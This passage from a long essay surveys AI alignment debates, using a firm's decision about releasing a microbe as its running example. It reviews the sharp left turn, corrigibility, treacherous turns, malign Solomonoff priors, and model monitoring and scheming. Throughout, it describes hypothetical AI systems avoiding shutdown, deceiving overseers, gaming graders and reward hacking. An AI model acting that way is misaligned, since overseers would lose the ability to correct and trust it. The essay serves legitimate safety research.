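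Dewey also noted that few AI researchers had taken up the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. It tentatively concluded from the reviews that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey recognised that a lack of supporters is weak evidence by itself, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy.

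He put the chance at about 20% that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place. He then lowered it to around 10%, because he thought it was more promising to have AI systems learn to reason from human examples and feedback. At 10%, he still favoured funding some of the work.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, and he pointed to the use of Bayesian arguments in machine learning. These examples show that theory can be useful, but they don't show that practical methods will fail without a complete theory of reasoning, because engineers use Bayesian ideas every day without one.

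Paul Christiano, whose writing had shaped Dewey's views, added in the same discussion that the theory also has reliability problems. Solomonoff induction and logical inductors, MIRI's method for handling logical uncertainty, both have weaknesses analogous to those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve them or formulate induction differently. This is a serious problem for the claim that theory is the way past the limits of induction.

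### Why abilities might carry over when aims do not

MIRI's later arguments depend less on the contents of a theory than on a prediction about generalisation. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that at some point an AI system's abilities would start to generalise far outside its training distribution but its good behaviour would not. He called this a sharp left turn.

He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in many video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. Then one of them becomes highly capable in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. What it learned about forming accurate beliefs still works in these fields, but what it learned about allowing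 shutdown stops working, and it begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful.

Soares expects this because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. One simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every way of adding up bags of apples. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its makers intended. Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

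If the firm's system wrongly believes that the microbe dies in cold water, for example, engineers can find out by chilling a tank. But no such test will show them that the system cares only about meeting the specification. Some beliefs also go uncorrected, such as those about fisheries thirty years from now, so the argument needs the extra assumption that skill at forming beliefs carries over from questions people can test to ones they can't. This assumption relies on inductive bias too, but it is fairly plausible because the tank and the sea obey the same physics.

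Good behaviour might carry over as well if it had a simple core. MIRI looked for one in a narrow case, seeking a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown. According to *AGI Ruin*, the search failed. Staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so Yudkowsky compares training it to accept shutdown with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer in training, but it will probably stop when the problems differ enough from those it was trained on. The failed search does not prove that no formula exists, and a trained system might accept shutdown reliably even if nobody knows a formula.

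The main evidence for a sharp left turn is human evolution, which was also the source of Soares's earlier example of contraception. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, but they never adopted natural selection's "goal" of passing on genes. Yudkowsky calls human evolution the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence.

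Evolution is only one case, and AI training differs from it in ways that may matter. A reader of Soares's post pointed out that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between the two, so the analogy alone can't separate good methods from bad ones. The same reader asked why skill at science should arrive together with the consistent pursuit of goals, even if both have the same underlying structure. For comparison, matter and energy are equivalent, but the Industrial Revolution gave people huge amounts of energy without letting them turn it into matter.

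Another reader noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI designs learn a world model and a goal separately and use the model to test plans. That reader expected this to help alignment carry over, but not nearly enough. Soares grants that human engineers, unlike natural selection, can foresee trouble and adjust the training. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also finds the analogy with evolution poor and presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than capability. It traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how autonomously AI systems will act and how much people will supervise them, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

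### Before and after a takeover becomes possible

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that does not require a sudden jump, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They say developers have to align an AI system before it can kill everyone or resist correction, and the alignment then has to last afterwards, in conditions where nobody could have tested it thoroughly.

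They compare this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. Bob could first act as mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so he never faces the choice he would face with an army behind him. If he would behave well without power and badly with it, he will pass every test in the town, no matter how many are run.

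Developers could try to trick a weaker system into believing that it can take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system that can be fooled this way is different from one that has built its own weapon or escape route and understands it in detail. Developers could also study the system's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. This might work with a good enough theory of cognition, but the theory's first real test would come when failure was already fatal. Having several superintelligences police each other has the same weakness, because it also has to work the first time.

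Even an excellent theory can fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics passed a huge number of tests, with only small discrepancies such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yet anyone who relied on it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example against developers who trust their test results, but it also counts against MIRI's original programme. People could test a theory of reasoning only on systems that are safe to run, and success there would leave the same doubt about whether the theory holds in new conditions.

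The divide may also be less sharp than proponents of this view suggest. An AI system with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected stronger rivals later, and its failure would warn developers. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agrees but replies that a system with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation. This seems right, although developers who had seen an earlier attempt fail would be better prepared.

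Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but Soares had already conceded part of the point in 2022. He wrote that language models' good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, and that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He could change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he did not say which levels.

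### The programme by 2026

Some of MIRI's predictions have held up better than others. Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano, who expected a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. Slower progress gives developers more intermediate systems to learn from. It also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a rapid gain in ability would break many safeguards at once, but there would still be a final step to a system that could take over.

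MIRI's message has changed. As Ngo understands it, MIRI once hoped to build AGI itself, based on its theory. Yudkowsky and Soares now conclude that Earth should back off from the problem entirely, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes MIRI as hoping that the public will respond to a blunt, unambiguous case against AI. Yudkowsky and Soares neither think alignment is impossible nor demand proof of safety. Yudkowsky writes that he would settle for a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doubts that anyone will find the textbook's ideas in time, when one mistake could be fatal.

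Some researchers are more hopeful about practical work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that certain older worries do not apply to language models and guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% finished. However, it doubts that researchers are on track to complete the rest before superintelligence arrives.

Ngo thinks MIRI and Christiano both valued an understanding of intelligence mainly for building aligned AGI from scratch. He now hopes to use agent foundations, the field that grew out of MIRI's programme, to align the neural networks that companies are building anyway. This partly answers the complaint that the theory describes agents nobody will build. The theory still has to pass Dewey's test of explaining or fixing a problem in a working system. For the firm, a theory would pass if it let engineers inspect the trained network and tell whether it approved the microbe because it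 predicted no harm or because harm did not affect its decision.

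## The view that learned judgement will be good enough

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey proposed training AI systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of. He had this alternative in mind when he lowered his estimate of how much a theory of reasoning would help. He thought there was about a 75% chance that other alignment research, especially this kind, was more promising than MIRI's.

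### Training the reasoning as well as the answer

Developers usually train an AI system to produce good results, and its way of reasoning develops as a side effect. Dewey wanted to train the reasoning directly. Ecologists might show the system how they would decide whether to release the microbe. They would look up what eats it, recall what happened when Australia imported cane toads to control beetles, and ask a colleague when they got stuck. The system would practise on other problems, and people would approve or reject the steps in its reasoning.

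Learned judgement could help with the lack of similar cases. Nobody has released a microbe like this one, but people have often had to think about unfamiliar things, and the system could learn from how they did it. It would still be using induction, because it would have to extend those habits of thought to a new problem.

Dewey thought that if people could be confident that a system had learned to reason this way, they could also be confident in its decisions, because a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorse. The system also wouldn't search for extreme cases unless human reasoning called for it, just as someone whose job is to make a town happier doesn't consider filling it with microscopic smiley faces. And it would pick up the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they aren't sure which theory of reasoning is correct.

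The steps give less protection if they tend to fail together. Suppose five checks would each catch a bad release half the time. If they are independent, one bad release in 32 gets past all five. If they all rely on the same wrong figure for how long the microbe survives in cold water, as many as half could get past. A longer argument is also more likely to contain a mistake. If each of a thousand steps has a 0.1% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, there is a 63% chance of at least one.

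Most such mistakes would be harmless, and a final sanity check would catch some of the others. But Dewey's argument works better against bad aims than against ignorance. People with false beliefs about fish could easily approve a plan that ruins the fisheries by accident, even though they would be unlikely to approve each step of an argument for ruining them deliberately.

### A broad target

Dewey thought the system did not have to imitate human judgement perfectly, and would have been much more sceptical if it did. He based this on an argument by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano pictures the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, in which the one right interpretation is surrounded by "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". He argues that even a system with a very vague understanding of people can tell that its user doesn't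 want to be killed. If its understanding is roughly right, it will ask the user what to do without manipulating the answer, and over time it will use the answers to correct its remaining mistakes.

Similarly, a new flatmate doesn't need to know which chipped mugs have sentimental value, as long as she asks before throwing any out.

Christiano gives a fuller version in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He calls an AI system corrigible if, among other things, it helps people notice and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. One such system would choose actions by predicting how its overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" It would let her switch it off simply because she wanted to, so it wouldn't need the formula for accepting shutdown that MIRI failed to find. If it considered an action because the action would mislead her, it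 could easily predict that she would object.

Christiano also expects a corrigible system to improve. Most agents would build successors that share their own goals, including any errors in them, but a corrigible system would want its successors to share the overseer's goals. Even if it understood those goals only roughly, it would know that the overseer would prefer it to understand them better. Christiano therefore compares a series of AI systems that design one another to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

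This depends on why the system cooperates. Christiano warns that if it accepts correction only as a means to its own long-term goals, a slight difference between its goals and the overseer's could make the system and the overseer adversaries. Taylor's argument about random goals applies here, because a system that seeks approval only so that people keep using it could earn the same ratings as a corrigible one.

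Yudkowsky objects that corrigible behaviour may seem easy to learn only because we look at it from a human point of view. He also objects that a system which seemed corrigible when it was less intelligent than people might act on the same principle in extreme ways once it was more intelligent. Christiano replies that predicting whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than coming up with the plan. He also expects corrigibility to influence how the system reasons, rather than to be a rule that it examines and reinterprets.

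His second reply describes a system that would be safe, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Christiano grants that his discussion mostly applies to the training distribution, and that learned corrigibility doesn't by itself protect against failures of reliability. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the system misbehave and trains it on them. That leaves a large gap in the argument for decisions as unusual as the one about the microbe.

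### When there is no time to correct

Suppose the firm's system underestimates how much people care about fisheries, but is otherwise well inside Christiano's crater. The firm asks whether to release the microbe. The system says it isn't sure what the coastal towns would want and recommends asking them. After a year of meetings, it changes its advice. Nobody could have undone the release, but that didn't matter because the correction happened beforehand. Many pivotal decisions can wait like this, and Christiano's argument is a good one for those decisions.

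Even with unlimited time to consult people, the system has to notice that it should. If the microbe's release appears in a long list of routine discharges, the system may approve it with the rest. Asking people is also more useful for correcting mistakes about their wishes than mistakes about facts. If everyone the system consults wrongly believes that the microbe dies in cold water, more consultation won't correct the error.

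Now suppose that a rival's microbe has already leaked and is doubling every six hours, so there will be 16 times as much of it tomorrow. The only known remedy is to release a virus that kills it, but the virus may also kill bacteria that fish depend on. Doing nothing is now irreversible too. A system with one roughly right interpretation of what people want might release the virus, while a system with another might not. Christiano says the good-enough behaviours converge in the long term, but here the system can decide only once.

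A system that described the risks honestly and let people decide whenever they had even an hour to do so would still be very valuable. But they would be deciding in a hurry, and if they simply followed the system's advice, its interpretation would have to be right on this particular question. The firm could prepare for the emergencies it foresaw by agreeing in advance what the system should do in each.

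### Whether failures will come early

Dewey accepted that without a theory of reasoning, developers might face many unforeseen problems. But he expected some of these problems to cause failures in earlier systems, where researchers could study them. If the failures showed that a theory was needed, researchers could work on one then.

His prediction has held up so far. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, lists problems that researchers have not fully solved, including dishonesty and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing what the developers wanted). Both appeared well before superintelligence. But Barak's list also shows that finding a problem early doesn't guarantee that it will be solved early.

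Even if nineteen of twenty serious problems show up in weaker systems and developers fix all nineteen, the last one can still make a pivotal decision go badly wrong, for example by ruining the ocean. Dewey was fairly sure that some failures would not appear early. One example he gave was the treacherous turn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to gain by behaving badly. Dewey also thought that early failures might be too rare, or might not point clearly enough to their cause.

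### Whether values carry over further than abilities

The sharp left turn that Soares predicted would be a treacherous turn on a large scale, in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not. Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that the reverse is more likely. He got the idea from a remark in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, and then train the main model to score well with it. The paper conjectured that the reward model usually generalises better than the main model.

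Millidge thinks this is because judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one. Reward models are often small additions to a large model, yet they work well. Language models learn about values from ordinary text because people love to discuss them, and Millidge thinks the models' moral judgements are not obviously worse than ours. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. He thinks few of adults' problems come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. A judge can also be cautious and treat unfamiliar outcomes as bad.

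He makes a good case that a system could recognise a ruined fishery as a bad outcome. But the firm has to judge a plan before its outcome is known. To judge the release, the system must first predict what the microbe will do, which takes ability as well as values. Judging can be hard even when everyone knows the facts, as it was in the Schiavo case.

A system may also judge well but not act on its judgement, just as people use contraceptives despite knowing that natural selection shaped them to reproduce. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the bias of training towards simple solutions does more to keep a system acting intelligently in new situations than to keep it in line with human values.

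Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that also learns habits directly from reward, though he says it is trivial to make a system plan for a given goal if it has an explicit model of the world. He adds that if developers train a powerful main model to score as high as possible on a weaker reward model, the main model may find flaws in the reward model. His argument therefore supports the claim that a capable system will contain good judgement, but does not show that this judgement will control what the system does.

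Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the main evidence on the other side, which comes from human evolution. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Pope argues that most animals lose nearly everything they learned when they die, so only genetic changes build up over generations. If a human brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of that learning through culture, knowledge built up roughly 100,000 times faster than it had through evolution. AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale, so Pope concludes that they have no comparable gain to make.

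Pope also rejects the comparison with contraception, because each person learns from scratch. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs than one system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one.

These are strong objections to the analogy, but a sharp left turn could still happen even if the analogy fails. Pope accepts that AI progress could still speed up quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects alignment methods to keep working if this happens. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and doesn't expect any of them to interfere catastrophically with each other. But the advances include more efficient arithmetic and better-tuned training settings, which change a system much less than the step to superintelligence might.

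Pope and Nora Belrose went further in their essay *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that human values must be fairly simple, since children learn them within a few years, and that each generation of controllable AI systems can help control the next. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objects that their evidence comes from language models, which developers can reset to repeat an experiment exactly. Even reading the day's news would change a system that keeps learning, so earlier tests might no longer apply. Developers could let copies of it learn in different settings and test them afterwards, but they would have to predict which settings mattered.

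### What laboratory researchers said in 2026

In March 2026, Barak gave this view qualified support. More capable models were better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed the written specification of how they should behave. He thought alignment was still improving even though the field had arguably passed the point where people could supervise models reliably. Because models showed little sign of scheming or collusion, developers could use some of them to monitor others.

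But he did not think alignment was improving fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes, and he said models were still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. If models began to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment, since the models often understand their situation. His graphs, described as fake in the title, illustrate his intuitions rather than data.

Alignment measurements already warrant some caution. OpenAI found that one model's honesty in alignment tests depended on its prediction of what the grader would reward, and that reinforcement learning had made it more sensitive to the grader's preferences. As a model like that became more capable, its alignment scores could improve simply because it got better at predicting what the grader would reward.

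Evidence on whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training is mixed. Anthropic gave a model an extra stage of training on a specification of its values, and reports that training it on simple conversations then improved its behaviour in complex tasks where it acted as an agent. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a similar extra stage affected behaviour on cases close to the training distribution, but in more realistic tests it made little difference whether the training documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

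Barak also disagrees with people who think current alignment is good enough for AI systems to finish the research themselves. He expects the work to take many rounds of experiments, in which AI can help but will not be a "magic bullet". *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also expresses discomfort with letting AGI align itself unsupervised.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He would do this only once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. It is difficult to know when a system has met those conditions.

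### The cost of rejecting what people cannot approve

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, raised a different problem in the discussion of Dewey's post. If overseers reject a powerful technique because they can't tell whether it is safe, their system has to compete with systems whose owners allow it. The firm might refuse to use a forecasting method that nobody understands, and lose its contracts to a rival that uses it.

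The firm might also make a worse decision about the microbe, because the method nobody understands could be the only one that correctly predicts what will happen to the fish. A superintelligence would be most useful where its reasoning went beyond what people could follow, and requiring people to approve every step would remove much of that advantage.

Christiano hoped to avoid this by breaking hard problems into steps small enough for people to carry out, with many copies of a reasoner working together. He wanted the result to be competitive with unaligned AI, but said his approach didn't strictly require it. MIRI's plan could succeed if one careful project gained a decisive lead, and he thought it fair to judge both approaches against the same goal. Dai answered that MIRI's theory might at least draw mainstream researchers away from designs that nobody understands. Another commenter thought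 neither approach was likely to produce competitive systems, and that safe systems would probably go on performing much worse than unsafe ones, in which case careful developers could compete only by staying ahead.

Careful developers might choose a safer system despite its drawbacks, but not everyone will. Byrnes expects that even if AI were easy to control, some people would still build systems that pursue a goal relentlessly, because they badly want to achieve it or just want to see what happens.

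Dewey himself thought that an aligned system far more powerful than a person might be much harder to build from learned rules of reasoning than from formally specified ones, and very little research had addressed this. He also allowed that there might be problems nobody had thought of yet. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that learned reasoning would be reliable only with help from parts of MIRI's programme, such as a form of Solomonoff induction that is safe from malign hypotheses.

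## Whether enough data removes the danger: the dispute over ideal induction

Dewey's mention of malign hypotheses refers to a long dispute about Solomonoff induction. No computer can carry out this method, but it is a good test case because it has unlimited computing power and covers every computable pattern. If even this method could go wrong on a pivotal decision, no matter how much ordinary data it had received, then bigger computers and more such data would not be enough to make an AI system trustworthy on such decisions.

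### A limit on total loss

Solomonoff induction predicts a string of zeros and ones, digit by digit. The string might encode the readings of a pressure gauge or all of the engineering firm's records. Each hypothesis is a program that gives a probability for the next digit. Its starting weight is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights make up the Solomonoff prior. The method predicts each digit with the weighted average of all the programs' probabilities. It then multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the digit that appeared.

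Suppose a 10-bit program treats each digit as a coin toss, while a 12-bit program predicts each digit with certainty and is always right. The shorter program starts with four times as much weight, but its weight halves with each digit. After two digits the programs have equal weight, and after ten the longer one has 256 times as much.

We can score the predictions with log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the digit that came up. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs one bit and 1/1,024 costs ten bits. Now write q(x) for the probability that program q gives to a whole string x, and M(x) for the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to it:

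M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x), summed over all programs q.

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For every program q,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

The probability M(x) that the method assigns to a string x is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each digit given the digits before it, so −log₂ M(x) is the method's total loss on the string. This loss exceeds the total loss of any computable predictor by at most that predictor's length in bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this inequality dominance and derives similar limits from it.

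For example, if some 1,000-bit program predicts the gauge perfectly, Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000 bits in total, however many predictions it makes. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the right digit a probability of one half or less, so it can do that at most 1,000 times.

This guarantee holds for every string, whereas the guarantees of learning theory require new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method succeeds in the long run even if we choose a terrible programming language for measuring length.

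However, the guarantee limits only the total loss, and the method can lose many bits on a single prediction. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that nothing useful can be said about the method's accuracy at a particular moment, because it covers so many hypotheses. They consider a string of 0s that changes to 1s at some point. At the change, the method loses about as many bits as it takes to describe where the change occurs. For a typical position near the millionth digit, that is about 20 bits, so the method gives the first 1 a probability of roughly one in a million.

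Each 0 can stand for a decision in which the firm should have approved whatever met the specification, and the first 1 for the decision about the microbe. After a million 0s, an ideal learner would be almost certain that approval was right again, so it would get the microbe wrong, but its total loss would still be tiny.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

An exception that arises by chance usually affects an unimportant case. In 2016 Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior also contains hypotheses that go wrong on important cases because somebody wants them to. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in detail.

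Suppose we use the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room. Another might simulate our universe from the beginning and then find the typing within it. The second program could well be shorter, because the prior ignores how long a program takes to run, and a universe may have simpler starting conditions than a room. An even shorter program might simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants are running a simulation of ours.

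Xu compares this to a programming language in which you have to type every character of a command ten times. The quickest way to write almost anything in it is to call up ordinary Python and write the program there. This shortcut also bypasses any safety features the clumsy language had.

He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, to estimate how short such a program could be. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the rule in as few as 6 bytes. He adds a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and instructions for which cell to read, for a rough total of 16 bytes, and allows for anything from 10 to 1,000. By comparison, he guesses that the observations available before an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information.

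The inhabitants of such a universe might work out which cells short programs read, and then control those cells. People could do the same in principle. The prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. Anyone who moved the iron would change that program's predictions, though the program is too long to have much weight. The inhabitants of a simpler universe might have better opportunities. They could send correct predictions for as long as it suited them, and then send a false one when somebody in our universe relied on the prior for a decision such as which AI system to switch on.

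Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and later switch to predicting wrongly without containing an instruction to switch. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the universe's inhabitants plan the switch. Similarly, an embezzler's genes contain no instruction to steal after twenty years of honesty. Xu is replying to the objection that a program that switches must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly.

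Besides the laws of physics, the true hypothesis has to specify the particular keyboard or gauge whose readings it predicts. The inhabitants of the other universe can find a target by thinking about who would use the prior for something important. Xu guesses that concentrating on suitable users increases the inhabitants' weight in the prior by a factor of a million to a billion, and that concentrating on important decisions increases it by another factor of a thousand. Together, these increases are equivalent to shortening their program by about 30 to 40 bits.

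These numbers are guesses, and the argument works only if many conditions hold, which Cole Wyeth lists in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The other universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing universes they will never visit, have plenty of spare computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals who are trying the same thing. Wyeth used to reject the argument and now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The blogger nostalgebraist says in *Am I confused about the “malign” universal prior argument?* (2024) that the argument has never made sense to him.

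David Matolcsi gives a version of the argument without Solomonoff induction in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). People ask an honest superintelligent oracle whether they would be happier in ten years if they went to war with their alien neighbours or gave in to them. The oracle reasons that a moment like this happens once in reality but perhaps millions of times in simulations that need few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It then works out what the simulators would want it to see, and advises surrender. Nobody would bother to simulate a choice between two valves, so the oracle would have an excellent record on such choices. Matolcsi thinks people could avoid much of the problem by asking about expected value instead of probability, since expected value gives a decision more weight when more depends on it. He also admits that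 the problem is unlikely to have practical consequences any time soon.

### Wentworth's argument from data

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the argument had to be missing something because it seemed to conflict with the guarantee. In a review of Xu's essay, he pointed out that with enough data, no computable predictor does better than Solomonoff induction in any computable world. Malign hypotheses lose their weight if they keep making bad predictions, so in the long run they have no influence left.

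Suppose a malign hypothesis starts with a 30-bit advantage over the true one, and the true one predicts almost perfectly. Each time the malign hypothesis gives a probability of only 1% to what actually happens, it loses about 6.6 bits. It still leads slightly after four such predictions but falls behind after the fifth. On Wentworth's view, people should therefore give the method plenty of data before asking it for anything. They could not know how much is enough, because no program can compute the length of the shortest true hypothesis in general.

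Wentworth also saw a limit to this guarantee. It is useful in worlds that a program can predict. But Solomonoff induction is not a program that a computer can run, so a world that reacts to its predictions may not be computable either. For example, a trusted forecast that a bank will fail might cause the run that ruins it. Somebody could even use a copy of the method to find out what the original will predict and then make the opposite happen. The inequality would still hold, but it compares the method only with computable predictors, all of which might do badly in such a world.

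The same trouble arises when a system acts on its predictions, because its choices determine what data it receives. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) demonstrates this for AIXI, the ideal agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction. For any computable policy, there is a version of the prior that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it deviates. AIXI then follows that policy unless the reward it expects from doing so also falls close to zero. The belief may be false, but AIXI never collects the evidence against it. In pure prediction, changing the programming language that defines the prior adds only a fixed amount to the total loss, whereas AIXI's initial bias can last indefinitely.

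Researchers already knew that Solomonoff induction works poorly when the world contains the predictor. Wentworth concluded that malign hypotheses are part of this same problem, and he expected a better theory of such worlds to eliminate them too.

### Decisions without feedback

Christiano was not convinced by Wentworth's argument. He replied that malign behaviour needs only some important decisions on which people can't get feedback and hypotheses that can recognise those decisions. A malign hypothesis can then be right about everything else and wrong only about those decisions without losing any weight. He didn't see how a theory of predictors inside the world would help, but he agreed that malign hypotheses wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from any catastrophe.

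This seems to be the better diagnosis. The firm's question about the microbe can have the same problem even if the system's prediction doesn't affect what happens to the microbe, as long as nobody ever tells the system whether its past answers to questions of that kind were right.

Wentworth replied that talking about feedback got closer to the central issue than his own explanation had. But he thought catastrophes were irrelevant, because feedback matters here as information, which does not have to come from a disaster. If people can tell which answer is right, they can put similar cases into the training data to eliminate the malign hypotheses before the system makes any real decision.

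Christiano added that people must also know which cases to include. They might find these cases in advance, for example through adversarial training, or learn about them from the system's mistakes if none of those is catastrophic. If neither is possible, the system may cause a disaster the first time it meets a case that nobody thought of, even if people know the right answer to any question that someone asks.

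The firm can train away a bad hypothesis only when it has both the relevant case and the right answer, and it could lack either. Suppose an order asks for a sterilised bacterial culture, but a clerical error has removed the sterilisation step. Any engineer would refuse to ship it, so the right answer is easy, but the training data won't contain such an order if nobody has imagined one. For the trade-off between noise and cheap pumping stations, the firm has thousands of cases but no agreed answers.

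Cooling towers and new alloys are easier because people can find or make the relevant cases and check the answers beforehand. The firm can't confidently do either for the microbe.

### Why more of the same data does not help

A short calculation shows how little a longer record can do. Take the true hypothesis and a bad one that gives identical predictions whenever feedback arrives and different ones elsewhere. Bayes' rule, which Solomonoff induction follows, says that

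odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under the bad hypothesis ÷ probability of the data under the true one).

Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the system observes, so the ratio of those probabilities is exactly 1 and the odds between the hypotheses never change. The odds depend only on the lengths of the two programs.

If the bad hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the true one, the odds in its favour are one to 2^20, or about one to a million. If it is 30 bits shorter, the odds are 2^30 to one in its favour, or about a billion to one. In both cases the odds are the same after ten pipes or a trillion. More data still eliminates other hypotheses, so the system will look better and better on pipes, but in the second case it will be almost certain of the wrong answer about the microbe.

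A few relevant cases could overturn the odds favoring the bad hypothesis, which data on a trillion pipes could not do. Suppose the firm could check the system's predictions about five releases, and that each time the true hypothesis assigned 99% probability to what happened and the bad one assigned 1%. Each check would shift the odds by a factor of 99, and five checks would shift them by 99^5, or about 9.5 billion. Odds of a billion to one for the bad hypothesis would become about 9.5 to one against it.

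That works for a hypothesis that is simply mistaken about releases. A malign hypothesis could predict correctly on any release that somebody was going to check and wrongly only on the real one. The five checks help against it only if nothing in them shows that they are checks. A commenter on Wyeth's post made the related point that a predictor with its own goals can have a very low total loss and delay a false prediction for any length of time.

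The 20 and the 30 are partly arbitrary, because they depend on the choice of programming language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that any string, however complicated, has a very short description in some language. It proposes using a "natural" programming language that doesn't favour particular strings in this way, but acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Changing the language alters the length of every program by at most a fixed amount. A few dozen bits hardly affect total loss over a trillion predictions, but they matter enormously for odds that no data will ever correct. A change of 50 bits is enough to turn odds of a million to one against a hypothesis into odds of about a billion to one in its favour.

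Even in the favourable case, there may be about a million hypotheses that are each 20 bits longer than the true one, and together they could have as much weight as it does. If each is wrong about a different decision, the chance of error on any one decision is still only about one in a million. But if they are all wrong about the same pivotal decision, because somebody cares about that decision, the chance of error there could be one half.

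### Feedback that arrives too late

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor had described a case in which feedback exists but comes after the decision. People give a predictor a long string of sensor data. A person in a sealed room will think for a year and then produce the next part of the string. People ask the predictor for that part now, to get the benefit of a year's thought without waiting.

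The firm might use such a service to ask what a marine ecologist would conclude about the microbe after a year in the room, and act on the prediction today. When the ecologist comes out a year later, the prediction turns out to be false and the malign hypothesis loses nearly all its weight, but the microbe is already in the sea. The guarantee has still held, because one bad prediction is well within the allowed loss.

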